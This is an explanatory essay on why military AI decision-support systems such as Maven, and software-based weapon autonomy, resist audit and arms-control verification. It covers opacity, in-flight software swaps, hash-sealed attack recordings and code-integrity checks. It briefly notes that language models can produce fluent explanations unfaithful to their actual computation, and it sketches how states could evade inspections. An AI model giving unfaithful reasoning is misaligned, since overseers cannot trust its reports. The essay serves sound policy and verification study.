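# Why military AI decision-support systems and software-based autonomy are hard to audit

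## What are military decision-support systems, and what does it mean to audit one?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people assessments, target nominations or courses of action, while a person formally decides. Armed forces use it for maintenance, supply, forecasting and war games as well as combat. Its most contested use is in targeting, which covers choosing what to attack and with which weapon, carrying out the attack, and checking the result.

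Military decision-support systems predate the current interest in AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the many kinds of software called military AI, dates the first decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives a simple example of the older type, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone with access can read the formula, and the same inputs always produce the same answer. Developers now train many of these systems instead of writing out their rules. They start with a machine-learning model, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, then run examples through it and correct the numbers until the outputs match the answers they want. The resulting numbers are called the model weights.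 After training on enough labelled photographs, the model can pick out a tank in a new picture, though nobody has written down what a tank looks like.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a system may describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict what will happen next (such as where enemy troops will move), or recommend an action, and that a single system may do all three. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the usual name but question the word "support", because it presumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when in some reported cases the software appears to have weakened it.

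### Where the line with autonomous weapons blurs

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines. It differs from a decision-support system in how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it.

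In practice, the same equipment can fall on either side of this distinction. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In its manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected. In its "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. Both modes use the same missile and radar. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's function can depend more on its configuration, its rules of engagement and how commanders use it than on any property of the machine.

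The line between decision support and autonomy can also blur on the human side. An officer who has to approve nominations faster than anyone could check them still formally decides, but may contribute very little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. American policy nevertheless follows the formal distinction. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision-support systems.

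### The Maven Smart System

The main platform of this kind in the US military is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to bring in software that could detect, tag and track objects or people in footage from surveillance aircraft and satellites. Palantir developed its platform for that project, and the platform has since expanded beyond it. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official Marine Corps message that describes a commercial software platform, owned by the government and operated by a contractor, that integrates data "to support all Joint functions".

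Maven consists of several layers, each of which works on what the layer beneath it produces.

- **Sensor feeds.** Satellites, drones, radars and other sensors supply the raw material, along with written intelligence reports.
- **Object detectors.** Trained models search the imagery for things such as military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. A detector typically returns an outline, a label and a score.
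- **Data fusion.** Software combines those detections with other records. Vincent mentions troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains.
- **Ranking.** The system puts candidate targets in order of priority.
- **Language model.** A model trained on text helps to process reports and to draft or summarise. Claude, made by the company Anthropic, reportedly had this role early in the 2026 war with Iran, before the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Palantir faced the job of removing it.
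- **Map display.** The user sees a digital map, with yellow outlines around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces or no-strike zones.

The person who decides sees only the top layer. An operator can also send a firing decision directly to a weapon from the same screen.

On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, making it about as permanent as anything the department buys. A related effort at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, also called Maven, gained that status in 2023. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026; CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, weapons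 and commanders) quotes a former senior defence official who thought Maven's function might change too, from proposing targets for people to review to serving as the platform on which the military does its targeting, which the official called "a big deal".

Every US combatant command was already using the Maven Smart System by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior official's figures of about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September. From 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report named after the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among the system's current uses, so the number of users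 is not the number of people choosing targets.

Stanley said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Because "helped" is so broad, nobody can work out from this total how many of the targets the software nominated and how many analysts had already listed by other means.

### From collection to the assessment after a strike

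Military doctrines divide the targeting cycle in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the effect. The phases overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one. They use software mainly once intelligence comes in. Its use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration, apart from some indirect influence through war games.

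Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imaginary case in which analysts ask a decision-support system to find and prioritise targets in an area. The software combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts by local residents about unusual military movements. It returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and civilian property.

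An analyst then picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with suitable munitions. After that, new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, so the system updates its damage estimate. The analyst, the commander who must authorise the strike and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the greater danger to civilians.

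People set the task, choose from the list, ask for options and approve the attack, but the software does nearly everything in between. It determines which vehicles reach the list and in what order, which weapons are considered, and what number appears beside the word "civilians". Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A lawyer who reviews the final proposal, however carefully, does not see the candidates that the software ranked too low to show.

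During the attack, software can track a target's location. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a person already marked as a target arrives at a particular place. Afterwards, software can help to estimate the damage and write the after-action report. If the detector that mistook a workshop for a weapons store also helps to assess the strike, it may repeat the mistake, and the strike may be recorded as the successful destruction of a weapons store.

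### The case for these tools, and the worry

One argument for these systems is that modern sensors collect far more data than analysts can examine, and unexamined data protects neither soldiers nor civilians. Software that sorts the data can leave people more time for questions that need judgement. It can also apply the same procedure to every image, which tired analysts do not. Speed matters too, because targets move. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) reports that Stanley demonstrated targeting on Maven at a Palantir event in March 2026 and said that the same work had "literally" taken hours when the effort began. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

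There is also a serious humanitarian argument for these systems. Some commentators cited by Blanchard and Bruun suggest that software could improve estimates of collateral damage, for instance by mapping the water and power systems civilians depend on. A commander with six options, including one with a smaller blast, is better placed to spare people than a commander with only one option.

Critics mostly accept that these gains are possible but have doubts about the conditions they require. In the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) argues that precision depends on the quality and age of the data, on what a system treats as suspicious, and on whether people have time to challenge the output. He points to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, in which targeting officials appear to have relied on outdated intelligence. Wood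 and colleagues add the psychological objections that the way a system frames a choice can undermine careful judgement and that a ready-made recommendation can encourage a bias towards action.

The evidence that these systems are fast is much better than the evidence that they are precise. Officials have an interest in promoting the systems, but the demonstrations and target counts they can show still make the speed hard to dispute. Measuring precision requires counting how often the software or its users were wrong. To do that, an audit has to establish what was at each site and compare it with what the system reported.

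### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people who need to know how it reached an output cannot find out. The sociologist Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguished three forms of opacity in civilian systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. Her distinction also applies to targeting software with little adjustment.

One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a state or a company. Maven involves both kinds. When DefenseScoop asked about the system's transfer from one agency to another, a Pentagon official declined to comment, citing operations security, and Palantir referred all questions on Maven to the Pentagon.

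Another obstacle is lack of expertise, because most officers, lawyers and legislators cannot read code or statistics. Training narrows this gap, but it has lagged behind the spread of the software. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formalised training because it was not yet a program of record.

The remaining form of opacity comes from learned models themselves, and neither disclosure nor better education removes it. An engineer with every security clearance and a complete copy of the model weights can follow each multiplication between a satellite image and the label "missile launcher" and still be unable to explain, in terms a commander could use, why the shape in the image received that label.

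The kinds of opacity differ between layers of a system. A hand-written rule that raises an alert when a ship crosses a boundary is opaque only to people who lack access or cannot read code, while an object detector is opaque in all three ways. Partly for this reason, Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another, and that people should specify which type they mean.

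### What an auditor can do

An audit is a structured examination of a system, its records and its use against a stated standard, by someone other than the people who built or run it. That standard might be an accuracy figure set in a contract, or the rule in the law of war that an attacker must take all feasible precautions to verify a target. Without a standard, an auditor can describe the system but cannot judge whether it passes.

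Suppose a system nominates a walled yard full of lorries as a missile depot, an officer approves the strike, and the yard turns out to be a repair garage. An auditor could approach the case in four ways.

She could inspect the system's hardware, code, model weights and training images. She might find, for example, that hardly any of the images showed garages.

An auditor could test the detector on a thousand images of yards whose contents she already knows and count how often it mistakes a garage for a depot. She can do this without understanding the detector's weights, but the images need to resemble the place where the military used the system.

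She could ask it for reasons. Some software highlights the parts of an image that most affected its label, and a language model can write a justification. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require reasoning traces that are both readable and "faithful". They include "faithful" because a model can write a fluent explanation that does not match the computation behind its recommendation.

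Finally, she could read the records. A good log would contain the image and its date, the version of the detector, the score, what appeared on the officer's screen, and how many seconds passed before the approval.

Secrecy can block every part of an audit. The nature of learned models mainly makes it hard to inspect a system or get reasons for its outputs. It interferes less with testing, which needs only inputs and outputs, or with logging, which needs only storage. A test might show that the detector mislabels one garage in fifty, but not what went wrong at this one. The log might show that, if someone decided before the strike to keep the image and its date. A system is auditable if its makers and users built it, recorded its workings and opened it to examination in a way that lets an audit reach a conclusion.

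## Why does inspecting the hardware not show how autonomous a weapon is?

Arms-control inspectors have examined equipment for decades, and the method works well when the thing an agreement limits has a physical form. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) gives the example of uranium enrichment, which needs large and obvious cascades of centrifuges. Conventional weapons have visible markers too, such as the bomb bay or hard points (fittings under the wings or fuselage that hold weapons) that an aircraft needs to carry bombs. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains that under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency in Europe, states supply photographs of their major weapons and report the gun calibre and unladen weight of their tanks.

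Inspectors could tell apart even weapons that looked the same. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were identical from the outside but carried different warheads, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that experts developed to distinguish the two by their neutron emissions. Trained experts can check such a measurement independently. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nothing comparable exists for AI.

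Software caused difficulty even in nuclear inspections, where a neutron detector's software is far simpler than a combat drone's. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired in February 2026. Inspectors who wanted to bring their own neutron detector had to send it or a copy 30 days ahead, and the host country could spend eight hours partly dismantling the equipment. Yet *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that inspectors checked the detector mainly by exposing it to a known radioactive source and seeing whether the count rose, with little or no testing of its software for tampering.

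### The same machine in both roles

A remotely controlled armed drone has a camera, a radio link, a computer and a weapon. The computer sends pictures to an operator, who chooses a target and sends back a command to fire. A programmer can make the drone autonomous by changing the software so that the computer chooses the target and issues the command itself. If the computer is powerful enough, the camera, the wings and the missile can stay as they are. Kallenborn notes that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely, much like the Patriot's auto-fire mode.

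In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, the former US Air Force Secretary says that the difference between an autonomous weapon and a human-controlled one is the trigger. In a modern weapon the trigger is a switch, usually a digital one, and the human decision reaches it as a message over a data link. To evade a ban, a state would only need to build into the weapon a way for software to close that switch. Kendall thinks inspectors could catch this only with extremely detailed design information and very intrusive access. He expects states to refuse both, and he doubts that such inspections would be feasible even if states agreed.

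Kendall also opposes a ban on other grounds, so he has some reason to stress how hard it would be to enforce. But Altmann, a physicist who supports a ban, agrees with him about inspection before use. Altmann expects armed forces to reject any reading of their control software as much too intrusive. Even if inspectors read the software and found nothing wrong, the owner could upload a version that allows autonomous attack soon afterwards. He therefore proposes checking after an attack whether it was under human control.

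A state can change software more easily than most things that inspectors have counted. Fitting a larger gun to a tank takes workshops and time, and inspectors can still measure the gun at their next visit. But if a state changes the code in its drones, it can restore the old version before the inspectors return.

Altmann identifies one rule that inspectors could enforce by looking at the hardware, a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles. Bomb bays, hard points and machine guns are visible whether a person or software controls them. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote, and he does not expect those countries to give them up soon. Kendall adds that such a broad ban would tend to cover cruise missiles too, which no major power would accept. States can more easily accept a ban on autonomy alone, but inspectors could not see in the hardware whether a weapon broke it.

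### A change of software in flight

A test in California on 24 February 2026 showed that an aircraft can change its software in mid-flight. The YFQ-44A is an uncrewed jet that the American company Anduril makes for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, a plan to fly drones alongside crewed fighters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the aircraft took off and flew by itself to a designated point, where it activated Hivemind, software from another company, Shield AI, and completed a series of tests. While still in the air, it switched to Anduril's own software, Lattice, repeated the tests and landed.

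An observer in the Mojave Desert with binoculars would have seen one jet take off, fly two similar sets of manoeuvres and land. She might have guessed from the repetition that engineers were comparing something, but the aircraft's shape, engine and antennas stayed the same throughout. She might have picked up transmissions with a radio receiver, though she could not have read the commands in them if the link was encrypted.

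The public learned of the switch because Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, mentioned it at a conference the next day. The transcript, Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), shows he named Shield AI but not the maker of the second package. Anduril identified it later.

An inspection on the runway might also have missed the switch. The aircraft changed software without landing, so it presumably carried both packages from the start. An inspector who asked to see the software in use and read every line of Hivemind would have learned nothing about the program that flew the second set of tests.

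A standard that the US government owns, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, makes such changes possible. It divides an aircraft's software into two parts and fixes how they exchange information. U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of briefing slides, assigns the parts to different suppliers:

- **Flight autonomy** comes from the aircraft's maker. It keeps the aircraft flying safely and performs basic functions.
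- **Mission autonomy** comes from a software company. It does the tactical work that a pilot would otherwise do, such as working out how to carry out an instruction from a person in another aircraft.

Any mission software that follows the standard can connect to any aircraft that follows it, much as keyboards from different makers plug into the same computer. The Air Force wanted this partly to avoid depending on one supplier, and partly to update tactics without repeating much of the work of showing that the aircraft is safe to fly.

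How long a change takes depends on what engineers have already done. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, a Shield AI employee said that fitting Hivemind to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. According to Open Arsenal's public page about the standard, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, users can move software between platforms in "hours rather than months". At the conference, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who leads the unit experimenting with these aircraft, said his goal was to report a fault after a flight and load a corrected version the next morning, though he thought that might be "a little ways off".

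The weeks of preparation would slow a state that wanted to cheat, but would not necessarily expose it. Engineers at Anduril and Shield AI prepared for the February flight with many simulations and ground tests of the hardware, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). Much of that work can be done indoors, out of sight of satellites and visiting inspectors.

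The Air Force plans to keep changing the software after the aircraft enter service. Under contracts announced in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, it can buy licences from any of six companies at any point over six years, and it intends to field about 1,000 of the aircraft. A change in the code since an inspector's last visit would therefore not be suspicious in itself, and she would have to work out what each change did.

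The February flight is a limited example because, by public accounts, it replaced one company's autonomy software with another's and did not remove a person from any decision to fire. The YFQ-44A was also never a remotely piloted aircraft in the ordinary sense. Anduril told Janes that during an earlier flight nobody flew the aircraft remotely with a stick and throttle, and that an operator pressed a button to start the flight and then supervised it.

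The Air Force requires a person to make the decision to release a weapon, but an observer can see little of that decision. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a simulated target. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense (2026) that the company's Lattice software received a target track (data on the target's position and movement), an operator then tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, a general said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the General Atomics aircraft in the same programme, the YFQ-42A, has since fired a missile from an internal weapons bay.

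Someone watching the July test could have seen the missile leave the aircraft, but not the operator's instruction. If software had chosen the target and the operator had given no instruction, the same aircraft and missile would have been an autonomous weapon.

### Complexity, invisibility and secrecy

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) names three obstacles to inspecting military AI: complexity, invisibility and secrecy. The code in a modern weapon is long, and even skilled engineers may not understand the parts produced by machine learning. A running program leaves no obvious outward sign, and no standard set of ingredients identifies an AI system the way centrifuges identify an enrichment plant. States and companies also guard their software to keep an advantage, and may not want to reveal which of their systems use AI.

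Complexity and secrecy overlap with the forms of opacity that Burrell described in civilian software. Invisibility is an earlier problem, because an inspector may not know that there is a program to ask about. It also makes the other two problems worse, because any unexamined part of a drone could hide a program that controls the weapon, so the inspector has to ask for access to everything. Examining that much complex software is an enormous job, and an owner who wants to keep it secret has a strong reason to refuse.

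Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors examine only the drone's subsystem that releases weapons and trace where its commands come from. The state would keep its navigation software and operating system sealed, and inspectors would assume that the sealed parts contain AI. The drone would fail the inspection if a command to fire could come from a sealed part, and pass if it could come only from a channel that inspectors had traced to a human operator.

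This would reduce the amount of code to read, but Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way. The inspection would also have to cover the ground station, since a program there could send the command in the operator's place. The owner could still change the code later, so Mittelsteadt pairs inspections with methods for detecting alterations.

### What the hardware still reveals

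Physical evidence can still rule out some possibilities. Specialised AI chips have received the most attention. Recognising objects in video takes a huge number of simple calculations, and these chips do many of them at once. Mittelsteadt reasoned that a large drone or vehicle that must react in real time would probably need one. If the subsystem that fires the weapon has no such chip and no connection to one elsewhere, AI probably does not control it.

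Kallenborn treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone cannot operate autonomously. That seems too confident for small or simple weapons, because a weapon that shoots at anything that moves needs very little computing power. Mittelsteadt accepts that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone, and Kallenborn himself mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

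Finding an AI chip in a weapon does not show how autonomous the weapon is. The chip may process sensor data for a human operator, or steer a drone in its last seconds of flight towards a target a person has already chosen. Inspectors would also need an agreed way to recognise an AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses the difficulty of defining one even for monitoring large-scale computing, where the chips are easier to find than inside a weapon.

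If a drone has no radio receiver or other means of receiving remote commands, nobody can have chosen its target while it was in the air. Kallenborn regards this as strong evidence of autonomy, and investigators could look for it in drones that have been shot down. But a drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch needs no command receiver either, and Kallenborn notes that arms-control advocates have shown little concern about drones that follow a pre-programmed route. The presence of a receiver shows only that a person could have sent commands.

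Sensors are also informative mainly when they are missing. A drone whose only sensor is satellite navigation cannot look for a target, so it can attack only a place that someone has given it. A camera could serve either an autonomous system or a remote operator. A drone with a camera, an AI chip and no receiver would deserve close attention. But a sophisticated military drone is likely to have a camera, an AI chip and a receiver, so it could be remotely controlled or autonomous.

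Very large AI models leave more substantial traces because developers train them on thousands of specialised chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that substantial preparation could make this kind of development no harder to check than problems nuclear arms control has handled before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests, among other methods, using instruments such as power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre does and comparing that with what its owner has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects undeclared data centres to be difficult to detect and recommends tracking the chips instead.

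These methods could support an agreement about the largest models, but they would reveal much less about a drone. Software that recognises vehicles in a video can be far smaller than a leading language model, and once engineers have trained it, they can copy it to any number of aircraft. Inspecting the building where they trained it would not show whether those aircraft wait for a person before firing.

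### When there is no weapon to inspect

Inspecting hardware reveals even less about decision-support systems, because they may add no military hardware at all. For example, an artillery battery might receive coordinates from a headquarters where analysts found targets last year by studying photographs, and where software now ranks candidate targets for an officer to approve. The battery's guns, shells, radios and crews would be the same as before. An inspector could take a gun apart and find no sign of the new system, because the software runs somewhere else and the gun receives only coordinates.

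Contractors already sell software of this kind. Fujimoto and Benz describe command applications that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A headquarters can run such software on ordinary computers connected to servers elsewhere. The Marine Corps could extend access to the Maven Smart System by issuing accounts, which would not be visible in satellite images.

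The hardware clues used to judge a drone's autonomy work less well for decision-support software. AI chips may be present, but in servers that also handle logistics or budgets, as Maven does. The sensors may be satellites and surveillance aircraft that the military owned before it bought the software. A command receiver is irrelevant because a person is already at the screen, and it is unclear what that person contributes.

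Two headquarters could have the same computers, software and number of officers. In one, an officer might spend twenty minutes checking each target nomination against recent images and reject several a day. In the other, an officer might approve each nomination within twenty seconds and never have rejected any. Both formally use decision support, and an inspector who listed the equipment in each would produce identical lists. To tell them apart, she would have to watch the officers work or read a record of what they did.

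## How could one state check that another keeps its weapons under human control?

An inspector who cannot tell in advance whether a weapon will wait for a person's decision may still be able to check afterwards whether it did. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes how a treaty could make this possible. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons but permit remotely controlled ones, provided that an accountable person selects each target and decides on each attack.

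Under one proposed scheme, a state records every attack by a remotely operated weapon and keeps the recording. It gives an international treaty body only a short code computed from the recording, which discloses nothing about what happened. If the treaty body later wants to examine the attack, it asks for the recording and uses the code to check that nobody has changed it.

### Sealing a recording with a hash

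The short code is a hash, a fixed-length string that a hash function computes from a file of any length. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function called SHA-256 reduces the King James text of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, to 64 characters beginning 675d77. The same text always produces the same string, but removing one comma would produce a completely different one. Nobody can recover the text from the string or, in practice, write a second text that produces the same string. A state that hands over a hash therefore commits itself to one version of a recording without showing the recording to anyone.

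The recording contains the video and other data on the operator's screen, a camera view of her hands on the controls, the commands the console received, and codes that identify her and the responsible commander. Two devices store the hashes, one at the control station and one on the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann call these devices "glass boxes" because anyone may examine their hardware and software, unlike those of a black box.

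Suppose an operator is flying an armed drone over a road:

- **14:02:10.** She selects a lorry on her screen.
- **14:02:31.** She presses the button to fire, and the glass box at her console notes the time.
- **14:02:32.** The glass box on the drone detects the launch of a missile. It stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data.
- **14:02:33.** The recording of the attack ends. The console computes its hash, which begins 7c1e, and the glass box stores this with the time of the command. The console also sends the hash and the time over the radio link to the glass box on the drone, which keeps a copy.

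Some weeks later, inspectors from the treaty body visit the base, check that both boxes work and copy their contents. The following spring, the treaty body picks this attack at random and requests the recording. Altmann expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year, so that the recording is no longer useful to an enemy. The treaty body computes the hash of the file it receives. If the whole hash matches the one beginning 7c1e, the file is the recording that the console sealed on the afternoon of the attack, and analysts can watch the operator select the lorry and fire.

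Suppose officials replaced four seconds of the video before handing it over. The new file's hash begins 3fa8, so the treaty body knows at once that the file is different, but not which part changed or why. A damaged disk would also change the hash, so the treaty body would have to open an inquiry and ask the state to explain.

The times provide a separate check, though the two clocks would have to agree to within a fraction of a second. If the console's box gave 14:02:40 for the command, the command could not have caused a launch at 14:02:32. If the drone's box held a launch time but nothing from a console, the drone may have fired without any human command. Alternatively, it may have lost its radio link just after the launch, which happens often where armies jam each other's signals, so an honest state could look guilty.

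A state that wanted to cheat would do better to falsify the recording before the console sealed it. A program could choose the target and send the command while a soldier sat with his hands on the controls, and the hash would still match. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and aim only for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed to build and test the scheme and systematically study how states might cheat.

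Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack need a different arrangement. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station just before striking, and that the station compute both hashes. The weapon's evidence then exists only at the control station, where the owner has more opportunity to tamper with it. This is a serious weakness, because many drones in current wars fly into their targets and explode.

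### How long the seal would last

A hash does not show who computed it. This matters little if inspectors copy the hashes in person from a box they have examined. But Altmann also suggests that the treaty body could download the hashes remotely, and it would then need proof that they came from the right box. A digital signature can provide this proof. The box signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and the treaty body checks the signature with a matching public key. Anyone who worked out the secret key could sign a false list and give it an old date.

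RSA, a widely used signature method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers made it easier to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and found an easier way to factor the keys. The 1024-bit keys are an old standard, and keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

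New methods can fail too. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working largely independently, found a weakness in about 60 hours. The weakness reduced the work needed to recover a secret key in the smallest test version from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from the US standards process. On 5 December, the Associated Press reported in *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (2026) that unreleased models from the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect data online.

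A treaty meant to last for decades should therefore not rely on a single signature method. The treaty body could re-sign its archive with a newer method before the old one fails. It could also store dated copies of the hashes in several countries, so that a forged list would not match them.

Hash functions can also fail, and Mittelsteadt notes that some with official backing have done so. If someone broke the function in use, a state could make a false recording with the right hash. He thinks such a break is very unlikely for the best functions, partly because Bitcoin relies on one and thieves have had a strong incentive to break it. But he wrote in 2021, before AI models began finding flaws that human reviewers had missed.

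### Opening only the part that fires

Sealed recordings would be more convincing if inspectors also knew that no program could send the command in the operator's place. Mittelsteadt's plan could help, because it lets inspectors trace the commands that reach the weapon-release subsystem while the rest of the drone stays closed. He calls the open part a verification zone and the closed parts quarantine zones.

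Engineers could separate the zones physically by leaving out any connection between them. Where the zones have to communicate, engineers could add a checkpoint, a small program that every instruction must pass through. A checkpoint might accept target coordinates from the navigation software but block an instruction to fire from the same source. Its code could be short enough for an inspector to read in full. However, a checkpoint may slow the weapon down, and a state that reveals how its weapon accepts commands makes the weapon easier to hack.

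After the inspection, the inspector needs to know that the code has stayed the same. Mittelsteadt suggests several ways to do this:

- **Hashing the code.** The inspector keeps a hash of the code and compares it with a new one at the next visit. A device on the drone could also compute the hash at intervals and transmit it. That device would have to read the code independently, because a dishonest program could simply repeat the old hash.
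- **Scrambling the code.** The owner gives the inspector a version of the program that runs normally but that people cannot understand, and she compares later copies with it. Mittelsteadt cites an estimate by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that the best existing techniques took only about a day to crack.
- **Listening to the computer.** Computers give off faint electromagnetic radiation that varies with the code they are running. A sensor could learn a drone's normal pattern and report changes. In research that DARPA funded, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers also affect the radiation, and a drone at war will meet plenty of jammers.

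Hashing is the most practical of these, provided that the inspector hashes only the verification zone. The US Air Force wants to be able to correct its drones' software overnight, and each correction would change a hash of all the software. If the verification zone is separate from the software that the Air Force updates, the zone's hash can stay the same for years.

### Evidence that the other side can collect

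Both of these schemes need the cooperation of the state under suspicion. Kallenborn is more interested in evidence that that state's opponents can gather without its help. Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones and lost many of them. Investigators can recover flight logs, altitude data, images and video from the wreckage, and organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace the origins of drone parts. This work is easier with commercial drones, whose components and software are well known, than with military ones, which may encrypt their data or self-destruct.

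Reaction time can be evidence too. If a drone turns towards a vehicle a fifth of a second after it leaves cover, an operator has not had time to receive the pictures, decide and reply. A state could hide this by programming its drones to wait a few seconds, but it would lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

The size of an attack may also indicate whether humans controlled it, since people cannot individually steer hundreds of drones that act together. Drones on pre-programmed routes can look like a coordinated swarm, so Kallenborn suggests watching whether they adapt to events. Altmann would count the groups that act independently. If thirty groups pursue thirty targets at once, the attacker should be able to name about thirty operators.

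None of these observations proves much alone, but Altmann would treat a suspiciously fast reaction or an implausible number of groups as a reason to request recordings. A sealed recording from a control station could have done much to settle a dispute over a drone in Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers there. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, though he acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it.

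### What research on large AI models adds

Most recent research on checking AI agreements concerns the largest models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes five ways to check work on these models, besides sensors such as power meters: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) focuses on large data centres, which should be fairly easy to check because intelligence agencies probably know where they are.

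The focus on size is deliberate, because checks on small-scale computing would need more precise methods and would intrude on ordinary computers. But in discussing limits on military models, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

Whistleblower programmes could still help verify that weapons are under human control, and they need no new technology. They are less promising where only a few people need to know about a violation. But an army that routinely let its drones choose their own targets would have trouble hiding this from its operators, instructors and maintenance crews. Gubrud and Altmann wanted national laws to require soldiers to report such violations.

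Researchers have also looked for ways to prove that the model an evaluator tests is the one its owner uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's sensitive data from the other. Such hardware could assure an auditor of targeting software that the detector she tested is the one in use at headquarters. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and most of the methods in this field need years of further research. Physical inspections can often replace these methods if states agree to be inspected.

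### The sceptics' case

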